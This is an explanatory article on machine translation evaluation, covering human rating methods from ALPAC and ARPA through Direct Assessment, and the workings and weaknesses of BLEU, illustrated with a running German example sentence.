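# How machine translation is evaluated: human ratings, word-overlap metrics, learned metrics and language-model judges

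## Why translations are hard to score

Machine translation evaluation means judging how good a computer's translations are. People can read the translations and rate them, or a program can calculate a score. Any such program is called an automatic metric, whether it counts matching words or prompts a large language model. Human judgment is slow and expensive, and judges often disagree. Automatic metrics are faster and cheaper, but they only approximate human judgment, and much of the field's history consists of finding out where that approximation fails.

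Three texts are usually involved. The source is the text to translate, the translation is the output under judgment, and the reference is a human translation with which a metric can compare that output. One German sentence, with a reference and two possible translations, is enough to show most of the difficulties:

- Source: "Der Ausschuss hat den Plan am Montag nicht genehmigt."
- Reference: "The committee did not approve the plan on Monday."
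- Translation A: "The committee did approve the plan on Monday."
- Translation B: "On Monday the panel rejected the proposal."

Translation A lacks a single word, "not", and all its other words stand in the reference in the same order. Anyone who relied on it would believe the opposite of what happened. Translation B has little in common with the reference beyond "on Monday" and the word "the", yet its reader would come away with the right facts. (A strict judge might object that a committee can withhold approval from a plan without rejecting it. Small disputes like this are one reason why human ratings vary.)

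### No answer key

A sentence can have many correct translations. The language-learning company Duolingo grades learners against large sets of translations that people have checked (Duolingo, 2020). Its *Using AI to open up bottlenecks in course content creation* gives the example of the Portuguese sentence "Eu sou um menino", for which "I am a boy", "I'm a boy" and "I am a child" are all correct. In 2020, Duolingo opened a research competition on producing such sets automatically. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, which reused the competition's data in 2022, reports an average of 300 accepted translations per English sentence, even though the sentences came from language courses.

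In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to write out every correct English translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Their annotators started with short phrases and worked up to longer ones. For the Spanish "primer ministro", for example, an annotator would type "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government", and the software would insert each of these into every larger phrase that contained the term. A sentence made of ten phrases with five wordings each has 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, versions. With all the annotators' work pooled, the median Arabic sentence had about 210 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence about 850 billion.

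Even these lists were incomplete. Dreyer and Marcu had to edit independent human translations to turn them into the nearest entry on the list. The edits amounted to 19% of the translation's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, and only about half of them were trivial (an optional "the" or "of", "this" for "that", a variant spelling).

They also measured how much using a short list of reference translations harms scoring. The figures below are average scores for Arabic sentences translated into English, rescaled so that 0 is perfect and 100 is the worst possible. BLEU is a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference. HyTER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the nearest one on the long list.

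| Method | Human translations | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 60 | 69 |
| BLEU, three references | 41 | 57 |
| HyTER | 18 | 34 |
| Human raters | 5 | 50 |

With one reference, BLEU scored the human translators almost as low as the machines, because two competent translators choose different words. Extra references widened the gap between human and machine scores. Dreyer and Marcu's metric, HyTER, widened it further in relative terms and ranked five translation systems in the same order as human judges did, which BLEU did not. They concluded that comparing words was a sound method but that the lists of references were too small.

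HyTER compares a translation with a list of acceptable ones, and a good enough list takes an estimated 4 to 7.5 hours of annotation per sentence. A test set of 500 sentences would therefore need at least 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, and a new set would need the same again. Human raters also distinguished human translations from machine translations much more clearly than HyTER did. Most later metrics therefore use one reference translation or none, and are designed to recognise good translations that nobody has written down in advance.

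### Segments, systems and missing references

Most human ratings of machine translation, and most comparisons between metrics, come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference in 2016, according to the preface of *The Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025). In its shared tasks, teams translate the same unseen documents, people rate the results, and metric developers try to predict those ratings.

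A segment is the unit of text that gets one score. It used to be a sentence, and it still is in the running example. In the WMT (2026) evaluation task, segments were several sentences long because the organisers wanted metrics to score each passage in context.

Segment-level evaluation compares single translations, while system-level evaluation compares two translation systems over a whole test set. A system's score is usually the average of its segment scores, as *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) notes, so a metric that scores some segments too low and others too high can still rank two systems correctly, provided it doesn't consistently favour one of them. A metric can therefore do well at one level and poorly at the other. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that metrics built on large language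 models led at the system level, while older metrics that compare the output with a reference led at the segment level. The segment-level result surprised them, and they did not claim to have fully explained it.

Quality estimation means scoring a translation using only the source text, without a human translation as a reference. This is harder in one respect, because the program has to work across two languages without a reference to help. But it is the only option when a company translates a text for the first time, since a company that already had a good human translation wouldn't need the machine's.

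References are getting scarcer even in research. For the 2025 evaluation task, professional translators wrote them from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. In its plans for the main translation task, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output instead, and left many language pairs without any human reference. Correcting machine output is cheaper, but the result probably keeps some of the original system's wording, which would give that system an advantage under any metric that matches words.

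### What people use the scores for

People most often use translation scores to choose between systems, such as when a researcher compares a new method with an old one or a company decides whether to release a new model. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) describes how Microsoft checked such decisions by having bilingual raters score translations, typically about 500 sentences from each of two to four competing systems. Many teams rely on a metric alone, and Kocmi and colleagues argue that relying on BLEU had held back the development of better models and led to bad decisions about which ones to release.

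Developers also use scores to train translation systems. The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, had a language model produce 128 candidate translations of each source text and used a quality-estimation metric to pick the best for training. The team then tuned its models further with several metrics as the reward. Expert raters confirmed that translations improved for most of the ten language pairs they examined. For the largest model, they found no gain in translation into German and a decline from Japanese into English, where the tuned model made more mistakes with names.

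A system optimised for a metric may get a better score than its translations deserve. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that an automatic ranking may be biased towards systems that use metric scores to choose among their own candidate translations. The official ranking was based on human ratings, and WMT's organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026.

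Developers also score single segments to filter bad translations out of training data, and translation companies do so to decide which segments a human must check before publication. In 2026 WMT added a task for the second purpose, in which a program must pick out the segments that contain no errors. This requires a definition of "no errors". For their entry, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, mainly counted a segment as error-free if human annotators had marked no error in it and had scored it at 85 or more out of 100.

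A program that decides which translated segments need editing can make two kinds of mistakes. If it passes Translation A, readers will wrongly believe that the committee approved the plan. If it flags Translation B, an editor will spend time on a sentence that needed no work. A stricter threshold reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second, so the right threshold depends on the text. A company would presumably be stricter with a medical leaflet than with hotel reviews.

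Telling flawed translations from clean ones also gets harder as machine translation improves. In *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, Garland and Berger (2026) tested four quality-estimation programs on English translations of Chinese texts by three systems of different quality. They measured, in effect, how often a program gives a flawed segment a worse score than a clean one, which guessing would achieve half the time. The best program did so 81% of the time on output from the weakest translation system and 72% of the time on output from the strongest. This is probably because good systems make fewer gross errors, and their remaining errors are easier to miss.

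### What it means to agree with people

Since there is no answer key, researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations. They call this meta-evaluation and usually report the result in one of two ways.

The first is correlation, a number that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they move exactly in step, around 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A metric's scores can correlate well with human ratings even if the two use different scales.

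The other measure is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. Suppose that human raters rank three systems X, Y, Z from best to worst, and a metric ranks them X, Z, Y. The metric matches the raters in placing X above both Y and Z, but it reverses Y and Z, so it gets two of the three pairs right. Ordering each pair at random would get about half right.

Kocmi and colleagues counted how often a metric and human raters agreed on which of two translation systems was better. They preferred this to correlation partly because some metrics spread their scores differently from one language pair to another, which distorts a correlation calculated over all language pairs together. Across 3,344 pairs of systems, the best metric they tested, a neural network named COMET, agreed with the human raters 83% of the time, and BLEU 75%. Part of the remaining disagreement was noise,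 since many of the systems were about equally good. In the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings differed by more than chance would explain, COMET agreed with the raters 96.5% of the time and BLEU 88%.

A metric's measured agreement with human ratings depends heavily on how different the competing systems are, so a metric that looks reliable on easy comparisons may be of little help with close ones. Agreement also depends on the human raters. For most language pairs in the 2025 task, Lavie and colleagues had two human judgments of every translation, so they could treat one set of human scores as if it came from a metric and see how well it matched the other.

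### The stages in outline

Human rating scales came first, in the 1960s. BLEU made automatic scoring by word matching standard after 2002, and METEOR, TER and chrF were developed between 2005 and 2015 to fix its faults. Direct Assessment, in which people rate translations on a slider from 0 to 100, dates from 2013. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark and classify each error, dates from 2014 but became central to research on metrics only around 2021. From about 2019, BERTScore and YiSi compared words by meaning, using numerical representations from neural networks. Metrics trained directly on human scores became prominent with BLEURT and *COMET* in 2020, and large language models began to be used as judges in 2023. Error Span Annotation, a cheaper way for people to mark errors, followed in 2024. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents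 its latest version, which shows the annotator several translations of the same document at once. WMT adopted this version for its 2026 evaluation.

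## Human ratings: adequacy and fluency scales, rankings and sliders

### Carroll's two scales

A translation can read well and still be wrong, like Translation A, so the early scales scored readability and accuracy separately. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes a careful early attempt. ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, reviewed machine translation for the US government. The committee funded John Carroll of Harvard's Graduate School of Education to compare six English translations of a Russian book on machines and thought, three by human translators and three by computers.

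Carroll's raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility, without seeing the original. On this nine-point scale, 9 meant "perfectly clear and intelligible", 5 meant that raters could get the general idea only after considerable study, and 1 meant hopelessly unintelligible. To measure fidelity, Carroll then had them read the original and score how much it added to what they had understood from the translation. A 1 meant that it added nothing, and raters had to give a 9 whenever the original reversed the translation's meaning. Translation A would therefore get a 9 on both scales, which is the best score for intelligibility and the worst for fidelity.

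Eighteen raters were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and worked from a careful English translation instead of the original. Another eighteen could read scientific Russian. After an hour of training, each rater scored 144 sentences in three 90-minute sessions, for a total of about 160 hours of rating across the six translations.

The raters who didn't know Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The raters who knew Russian took longer and did not distinguish the six translations any better. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones, so Carroll advised rating a large sample of sentences, with at least three or four raters.

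The two scales were nearly redundant. Translations that scored well for intelligibility also scored well for fidelity, and the scales differed on only a few sentences. This is probably because machine output in the 1960s was usually garbled when it was wrong, since only a system that writes fluent English can make an error like the one in Translation A.

### The ARPA evaluations

In 1991 the US defence research agency ARPA began evaluating three translation systems that it funded. The systems were hard to compare because each translated from a different language and their methods were very different. For the first comprehension test, in 1992, professionals translated English news articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the systems translated them back into English, and readers answered multiple-choice questions about the output. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) explain in *The ARPA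 MT Evaluation Methodologies* that the test was flawed because nobody could tell whether a poor result came from the system or from the professional who had prepared its input. Later tests started from texts originally written in the foreign language.

ARPA also convened panels of professional translators, who graded the output on a scale modelled on one the US government used for human translators. Few experts could spare a week or more, and those who could struggled to reach a consensus. The machines also made so many errors that the organisers had to alter the grading limits. They replaced the panels with two simpler tasks for people who knew only English:

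- For adequacy, raters saw a professional translation cut into fragments and judged how much of each fragment's information appeared in the machine's version.
- For fluency, they judged whether each sentence read like good English, without seeing a correct translation.

In a trial of the new tasks, White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that rating a passage took 11 minutes for adequacy and 4 for fluency, compared with 26 for the expert panel. They also measured how far apart the systems' average scores were, relative to the spread of scores within each system. This ratio was 2.2 for the panel, 4.1 for adequacy on a five-point scale and 3.3 for fluency. The trial had only nine raters, but it suggested that the new tasks distinguished systems better than the panel did.

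In January 1994, thirty evaluators made an average of 769 judgments each in a single day. Teenagers and people in their early twenties had tended to skip items, but a compulsory ten-minute break almost eliminated the problem. White and colleagues converted each five-point rating to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then averaged the results over a passage. On French texts, IBM's system scored 0.64 for adequacy and 0.52 for fluency, and readers of its output answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly. Comprehension scores separated the research systems much less clearly than adequacy and fluency scores did.

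Averaging over fragments can hide a serious error. Suppose the reference in the running example is cut into "The committee", "did not approve", "the plan" and "on Monday". Translation A earns no marks for "did not approve" and full marks for the other three fragments, so it scores 0.75 for adequacy even though it states the opposite of the reference.

### Five-point scales and the problem of agreement

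The Linguistic Data Consortium, which develops language data for research, later wrote two five-point scales for the US government's yearly translation evaluations. The scales became the most widely used method of human evaluation, and WMT adopted them in 2006.

| Score | Adequacy: how much of the reference's meaning the translation expresses | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
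| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Judges had no instructions on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one level from the next. A judge who counts missing words might give Translation A a 4, since only one is missing, while a judge who considers what the reader will believe might give it a 1. Carroll had an explicit rule for this case, but the newer scale did not.

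*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) measured how much the judges disagreed. More than 100 people spent 330 hours on that year's WMT evaluation. They sometimes used the five-point scales and sometimes ranked competing translations of a sentence, or of a highlighted phrase within it, from best to worst.

Raw percentages of agreement are misleading, because two people choosing at random will sometimes agree. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

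κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two judges gave a translation the same fluency score 40% of the time, and Callison-Burch and colleagues put chance agreement on a five-point scale at 20%, so κ is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.25. For rankings they put chance agreement at a third, since the first of two translations can be better, worse or equal. They calculated both figures as if judges chose every option equally often. If most scores are 3s and 4s, chance agreement is higher and the true κ is lower.

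| Task | Two judges agree | κ, two judges | κ, same judge twice | Seconds per sentence or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 40% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 26, including adequacy |
| Adequacy score | 38% | 0.23 | 0.47 | 26, including fluency |
| Ranking sentences | 58% | 0.37 | 0.62 | 20 |
| Ranking phrases | 69% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11 |

Ranking was faster and more consistent than the scales, so Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended using it instead. They also found, as Carroll had, that fluency and adequacy scores rose and fell together, and suspected that judges had trouble separating the two. WMT dropped the scales after 2007.

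The gain from ranking whole sentences was smaller than it appears in the table. When Callison-Burch and colleagues looked only at which of two translations a judge had scored higher, κ was 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy. Ranking improved on those values by less than 0.1. Judges often disagreed about which translation was better, in addition to differing in strictness.

### Relative ranking

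Sentence ranking remained WMT's official method until 2016. An annotator saw the source, a reference and up to five translations by different systems in random order, and ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed. If the order was C, A, B, D, E, then C had beaten four systems, A three, B two and D one, so this ranking produced ten pairwise results.

Ranking five translations at once made each comparison quick. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that three five-way rankings took an average of 5 minutes and 12 seconds, or about ten seconds per pair. The whole campaign still took 939 hours of work by 150 annotators, whose rankings yielded 569,287 pairwise results. Nearly half of those results arose because systems that had produced identical translations shared a rank.

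*Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) describes several flawed attempts to turn these results into a ranking of systems. Until 2011, a system's score was its wins plus ties, divided by all its comparisons, so a system that tied every time would have scored 100%. In 2012 and 2013, WMT ignored ties and averaged each system's share of wins over its opponents. Under this method, a system that beat a rival five times and tied with it 95 times counted as winning 100% of their meetings. Sakaguchi and colleagues also objected that simple win ratios ignore the strength of opponents, so a system could rank highly because it happened to meet weak ones.

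Their alternative was TrueSkill, a method that Microsoft had developed to rate players on its Xbox Live gaming service. TrueSkill stores two numbers for each system: an estimate of its ability (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (a variance, σ²). After each comparison, the winner's μ goes up and the loser's goes down. For the winner, the change is

new μ = old μ + (σ² / c) × v

where c combines the uncertainty about both systems with a constant, and v measures how surprising the result was. Leaving aside the allowance for ties, v is φ(t) / Φ(t). Here t is the winner's μ minus the loser's, divided by c, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. If the favourite wins with t = 1, v is 0.29. If the underdog wins, t is −1 and v is 1.53, so an upset moves the estimates about five times as far. A large σ² also makes the change bigger, so early results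 matter more than later ones.

These estimates show which systems are closely matched, so annotators can spend their time comparing those instead of confirming that a good system beats a bad one. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that TrueSkill predicted annotators' judgments more accurately than competing methods and needed fewer comparisons. WMT used TrueSkill for its official rankings from 2014 to 2016.

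Rankings record the order of translations but not how good each one is, and no formula can recover that missing information. Five excellent translations and five dreadful ones can produce the same ranking, so the results do not show how good a system is, how far it leads the next one, or how much systems improve from one year to the next. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) had to collect new ratings of individual translations to estimate five years of progress. The number of possible pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for 10 systems to 190 for 20.

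The better agreement of 2007 did not last. *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) lists WMT's κ between judges as 0.40, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.37 for 2011 to 2014. Most of the judges were researchers who had entered their own systems, and they slightly favoured those systems even though they did not know which system had produced which translation.

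### Direct Assessment

Direct Assessment returned to scoring one translation at a time, but replaced the five-point scale with a 100-point slider that shows raters no numbers. For adequacy, raters see the reference in grey and the translation in black, and indicate how far they agree that the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the grey text. For fluency, they see only the translation. Neither task requires knowledge of the source language, so researchers could recruit raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. However, the adequacy task assumes that the reference is right, and raters who can't see the source may mark down a correct translation that differs from the reference.

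The slider alone did not make raters agree more. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared it with five buttons on a fluency task, sorting the slider scores into five bands to calculate kappa (κ) for both. Between raters, κ was 0.16 for the buttons and 0.12 for the slider. Removing unreliable raters and adjusting for individual strictness raised the slider's κ to only 0.17. Raters' consistency with themselves did improve, from 0.50 to 0.65 after the unreliable raters were removed.

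Direct Assessment therefore depends on three further steps: finding the careful raters, adjusting their scores to a common scale, and averaging many of them.

In the 2015 study, each batch of 100 translations contained 70 ordinary machine translations and 30 controls. Ten controls were exact repeats, ten were human references, and ten were damaged copies of machine translations in the same batch. For the adequacy task, a program deleted a run of words in proportion to the translation's length. Translation B has seven words and would lose three, leaving perhaps "On Monday the proposal." For the fluency task, the program copied two words and inserted them elsewhere in the sentence.

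At least 40 other items separated the two members of each pair, so raters were unlikely to remember their first score. A careful rater should mark the damaged copy well below the original and give a repeated item roughly the same score twice. Graham and colleagues kept only raters whose scores differed significantly more between originals and damaged copies than between repeated items. This test doesn't require agreement with an expert, so a harsh but consistent rater can pass. In the Spanish-to-English adequacy task, only 94 of 319 workers passed, and the researchers discarded about 65% of the ratings.

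**Standardised scores.** Some raters are stricter than others, and some use more of the slider. To correct for both, Graham and colleagues subtracted a rater's own average from each score and divided the result by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Suppose that a strict rater happens to get Translation B and a lenient one gets Translation A:

| Rater | Average | Standard deviation | Translation | Raw score | Standardised score |
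|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 10 | B | 55 | (55 − 40) / 10 = +1.5 |
| Lenient | 70 | 20 | A | 60 | (60 − 70) / 20 = −0.5 |

The raw scores wrongly put A five points ahead of B. After standardisation, B is well above its rater's average and A is below its rater's. Standardising would mislead if the "lenient" rater had simply received better translations, so each batch contained about the same number of translations from every system. A standardised score of 0 only means average for that rater, so researchers still need the raw averages to judge how good the translations are.

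A single slider score is unreliable, but averaging many scores reduces the random error. If individual standardised scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent scores has a typical error of 0.1, and the average of 1,600 has a typical error of 0.025. This works for comparing systems, but to score one segment reliably, many people would have to rate that same segment. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that most raters share, such as failing to notice a subtle mistranslation.

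Graham and colleagues tested the whole procedure in 2015 by repeating WMT's 2012 evaluation for Spanish and English in both directions. The systems came out in a similar order to WMT's. With the same number of judgments per system, Direct Assessment found significant differences in 70% of Spanish-to-English system pairs and 66% of English-to-Spanish pairs, compared with 20% and 16% for relative ranking. Counting judgments this way assumes that one slider score takes as much effort as one pairwise result, which is debatable, since a five-way ranking yields ten pairwise results at once.

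The ratings cost about $40 per system for each language direction and each criterion (adequacy or fluency), partly because workers were paid very little. They received 90 cents for 100 adequacy ratings. Those who passed the checks on the Spanish-to-English task averaged 25.5 seconds per rating, so they earned about $1.27 an hour. Graham and colleagues reported that offering $1 or more per batch attracted many more workers whose ratings were unusable.

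WMT tried Direct Assessment alongside ranking in 2016. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016), a conference presentation, reported that the two methods' results correlated highly and estimated that ranking took about 8 hours of annotation per system, compared with 2.5 for the slider. The adequacy version became WMT's official method in 2017, and its scores were later used to train learned metrics. But researchers were already finding that crowd workers missed subtle errors that professional translators caught, as *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) recounts, and this weakness mattered more as translation systems improved.

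## How BLEU works and where it fails

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", scores machine translations by counting the words and short phrases they share with human references. IBM researchers developed it because human evaluations could take months, while developers changed their translation systems daily and needed to know which changes had helped. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) assumed in *BLEU* that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

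### From matching words to a score

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference. A bad translation can score high on precision alone. Papineni and colleagues imagined a system that outputs "the the the the the the the" when the reference is "The cat is on the mat." Every word of the output occurs in the reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which means counting each word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The reference contains "the" twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

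BLEU repeats this count for sequences of two, three and four words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so "the plan on" is a 3-gram. Matching single words suggest that a translation has the right content, and matching longer n-grams suggest that it reads naturally. Papineni and colleagues stopped at four words because the resulting scores agreed best with their English-speaking judges, though three or five worked about as well.

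In the running example, the reference is "The committee did not approve the plan on Monday." Translation A leaves out "not", and Translation B is "On Monday the panel rejected the proposal." If the full stop counts as a word and capital letters don't matter, the matches are:

| | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| 2-grams | 7 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| 3-grams | 5 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
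| 4-grams | 3 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

BLEU then combines the four precisions using their geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root. Precisions shrink quickly as n-grams get longer, so single words would dominate an ordinary average. For A, the geometric mean is (1 × 0.875 × 0.714 × 0.5)<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 0.748.

Precision does not penalise a translation for leaving things out. The two-word output "of the" would have perfect precision against any reference that contains that phrase. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the reference's words that the translation contains. But with several references, recall can reward a bad translation. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the highest recall would be "I always invariably perpetually do".

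BLEU has a brevity penalty instead. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is

BP = exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise.

Translation A has nine words and the reference ten, so BP is exp(1 − 10/9), or 0.895. Translations that are too long need no separate penalty, because their surplus words already lower the precision. The whole formula is

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

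where pₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n and each weight wₙ is normally 1/4. Averaging the logarithms and then undoing the logarithm gives the same result as taking the fourth root. Translation A therefore scores 0.895 × 0.748, or about 0.67. Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100 and speak of points, so they would report this as 67.

Translation B is the better translation, but it scores 0 because it has no matching 4-gram, which makes one factor in the product zero. A correct translation can score lower than A even when it is almost identical to the reference. For example, "The committee did not approve the proposal on Monday" scores 0.66, slightly less than A, because the word "proposal" causes more n-gram mismatches than the missing "not" does in A.

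Extra references help because an n-gram counts as a match if it appears in any of them. Clipping limits each n-gram to its highest count in any single reference, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the translation. If a second translator had written "On Monday the committee rejected the plan," B would match six words, three 2-grams and one 3-gram. It would receive no brevity penalty because it is as long as the new reference, but its score would still be 0 because none of its 4-grams match.

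### Why BLEU is unsafe for single sentences

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, which very rarely have no matching 4-grams. For each n-gram length, they added up the matches from all sentences and divided by the total number of n-grams to get a single precision, instead of averaging sentence scores. If A and B formed a two-sentence test set, 14 of their 17 words and 3 of their 11 4-grams would match. With the brevity penalty, also calculated once from the total lengths, the set would score 0.39, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.33.

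Calculating BLEU for a single sentence requires replacing any zero match counts with positive values, which is called smoothing. A common method counts the first zero as half a match and the next as a quarter. B would then score about 0.11. Other methods would give B different scores, but none of the methods would put it above A.

Even without zeros, a sentence's score depends heavily on the reference translator's wording. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia". They expected the effects of such differences in wording to cancel out over a large test set, but much of the later criticism of BLEU concerns cases where these differences favour one kind of system.

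### The founding experiment

To test BLEU, Papineni and colleagues collected five English translations of about 500 sentences from Chinese news stories. Three came from commercial translation systems and two from human translators, one a native English speaker and the other a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. With two references per sentence, the systems scored 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093. The native English speaker scored 0.257 and the other translator 0.193.

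Twenty judges then rated 250 translations, five for each of 50 source sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers who judged only how readable and fluent the English was. The other ten were native Chinese speakers living in the United States, who could compare the English with the Chinese original. None of the twenty was a professional translator. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

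These correlations come from only five translators, two human and three machine, and the humans scored far above the machines, so most of the comparisons were easy. The closest comparison, between the two better machines, is stronger evidence. The English speakers rated one just 0.114 points higher on the five-point scale, and BLEU also ranked it higher. When Papineni and colleagues split the test set into 20 blocks, the difference in BLEU was consistent enough across them to be statistically significant.

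BLEU's scores matched the bilingual judges' ratings less well for the two human translators. These judges could not reliably tell the translators apart, but BLEU scored the native speaker a third higher. Papineni and colleagues suspected that the judges had paid more attention to meaning than to fluency.

They also tested how the number of references affected scores. The better human translator's score rose from 0.257 with two references to 0.347 with four, so scores based on different numbers of references are not comparable. The ranking of the five translators stayed the same with only one reference per sentence, chosen at random from four references by different translators. They suggested that one reference per sentence might be enough for a large test set if the references came from more than one translator. Single references later became the norm.

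### Faster comparisons and automatic tuning

The US government adopted BLEU before the conference paper appeared. IBM presented the method in July 2001 at a meeting of TIDES, a research programme run by DARPA (formerly ARPA), and Papineni and colleagues' IBM report followed in September. According to Doddington (2002), DARPA then commissioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a scoring tool, which became the programme's main measure of translation quality. A team could now change its system, translate a test set overnight and see in the morning whether the score had risen. Once the reference translations had been paid for, each further test cost almost nothing.

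Coughlin (2003), at Microsoft, compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations and found that BLEU scores tracked them closely when the test set stayed the same or was large enough, even with only one reference translation. She also suggested that judges without enough context or expertise may fall back on something like word matching themselves, which could explain why they agreed with BLEU.

A cheap score also made it possible to tune systems automatically. The statistical translation systems of the time gave each candidate translation several separate scores, such as how likely its phrases were as translations of the source and how natural the sentence was in the target language. They multiplied each of these by a weight and chose the candidate with the highest total. Developers had been setting the weights to make good translations probable under the model, which did not necessarily produce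 the best output. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, set them to improve the evaluation score directly:

1. The system translates a set of sentences that have references, and keeps a list of its best candidates for each.
2. A program looks for weights that would put candidates with a high combined BLEU score at the top of the lists.
3. The system translates the sentences again with the new weights and adds any new candidates to the lists. The process repeats until it finds no more.

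The second step is difficult because BLEU doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A small change in a weight usually has no effect, but the score jumps when a different candidate moves to the top of a list. Och varied one weight at a time, calculated exactly where those jumps occur, and chose the interval between them with the best score.

Within about a decade, virtually all modern statistical systems used this kind of tuning, according to a survey by Neubig and Watanabe (2016). As a result, developers often judged a system with the same formula they had tuned it to.

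### Scrambled sentences with the same score

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Their first argument was that BLEU checks the order of words within an n-gram but not where the n-gram appears in the sentence. A translated sentence can therefore be cut wherever two neighbouring words do not appear as a pair in the reference, and the pieces can be put in any order without lowering the BLEU score.

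Translation A has one such place, between "did" and "approve". Swapping the pieces on either side gives "approve the plan on Monday. The committee did", which contains the same matching n-grams and also scores 0.67.

A translation can be cut between any two neighboring words that don't form a matching 2-gram, and the pieces can be reordered without losing a match. Weaker translations have fewer matching 2-grams, so they can be cut in more places. A translation with k words and b matching 2-grams splits into k − b pieces, which can go in (k − b)! orders (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k − b). Callison-Burch and colleagues took a machine translation about a prisoner, which began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It had 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 matching 2-grams, so its 8 pieces could go in 8!, or 40,320, orders. One of them starts "which will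 he was, when taken Appeared calm". Some sentences in the same evaluation had more than 10<sup>73</sup> possible orders.

BLEU also treats all words that don't appear in the references the same. "When" and "taken" were not in any of the references for that sentence, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower its score. BLEU gives every word the same weight, so leaving out "not" brings no extra penalty even when it reverses the meaning.

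These examples show that very different translations can get the same score, and that a rise in BLEU may not be an improvement a reader would notice. They don't prove that BLEU ranks actual systems badly, because no real system shuffles its output at random. The problem also shrinks as translations get closer to the references, since there are fewer places to split and reorder the text without lowering the score.

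### Systems built in different ways

Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU failed in practice. In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked one entry first out of seven, while BLEU ranked it sixth. One sentence in that entry stated that an Iranian minister "will not attend" a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of "interfering" in Iraq. The reference shown beside it used "would boycott" and "meddling". Two judges gave the entry's sentence 5 and 4 for adequacy. They gave another entry's translation, which had about as many matching n-grams, 3 and 2 because it did not make clear that the minister was staying away.

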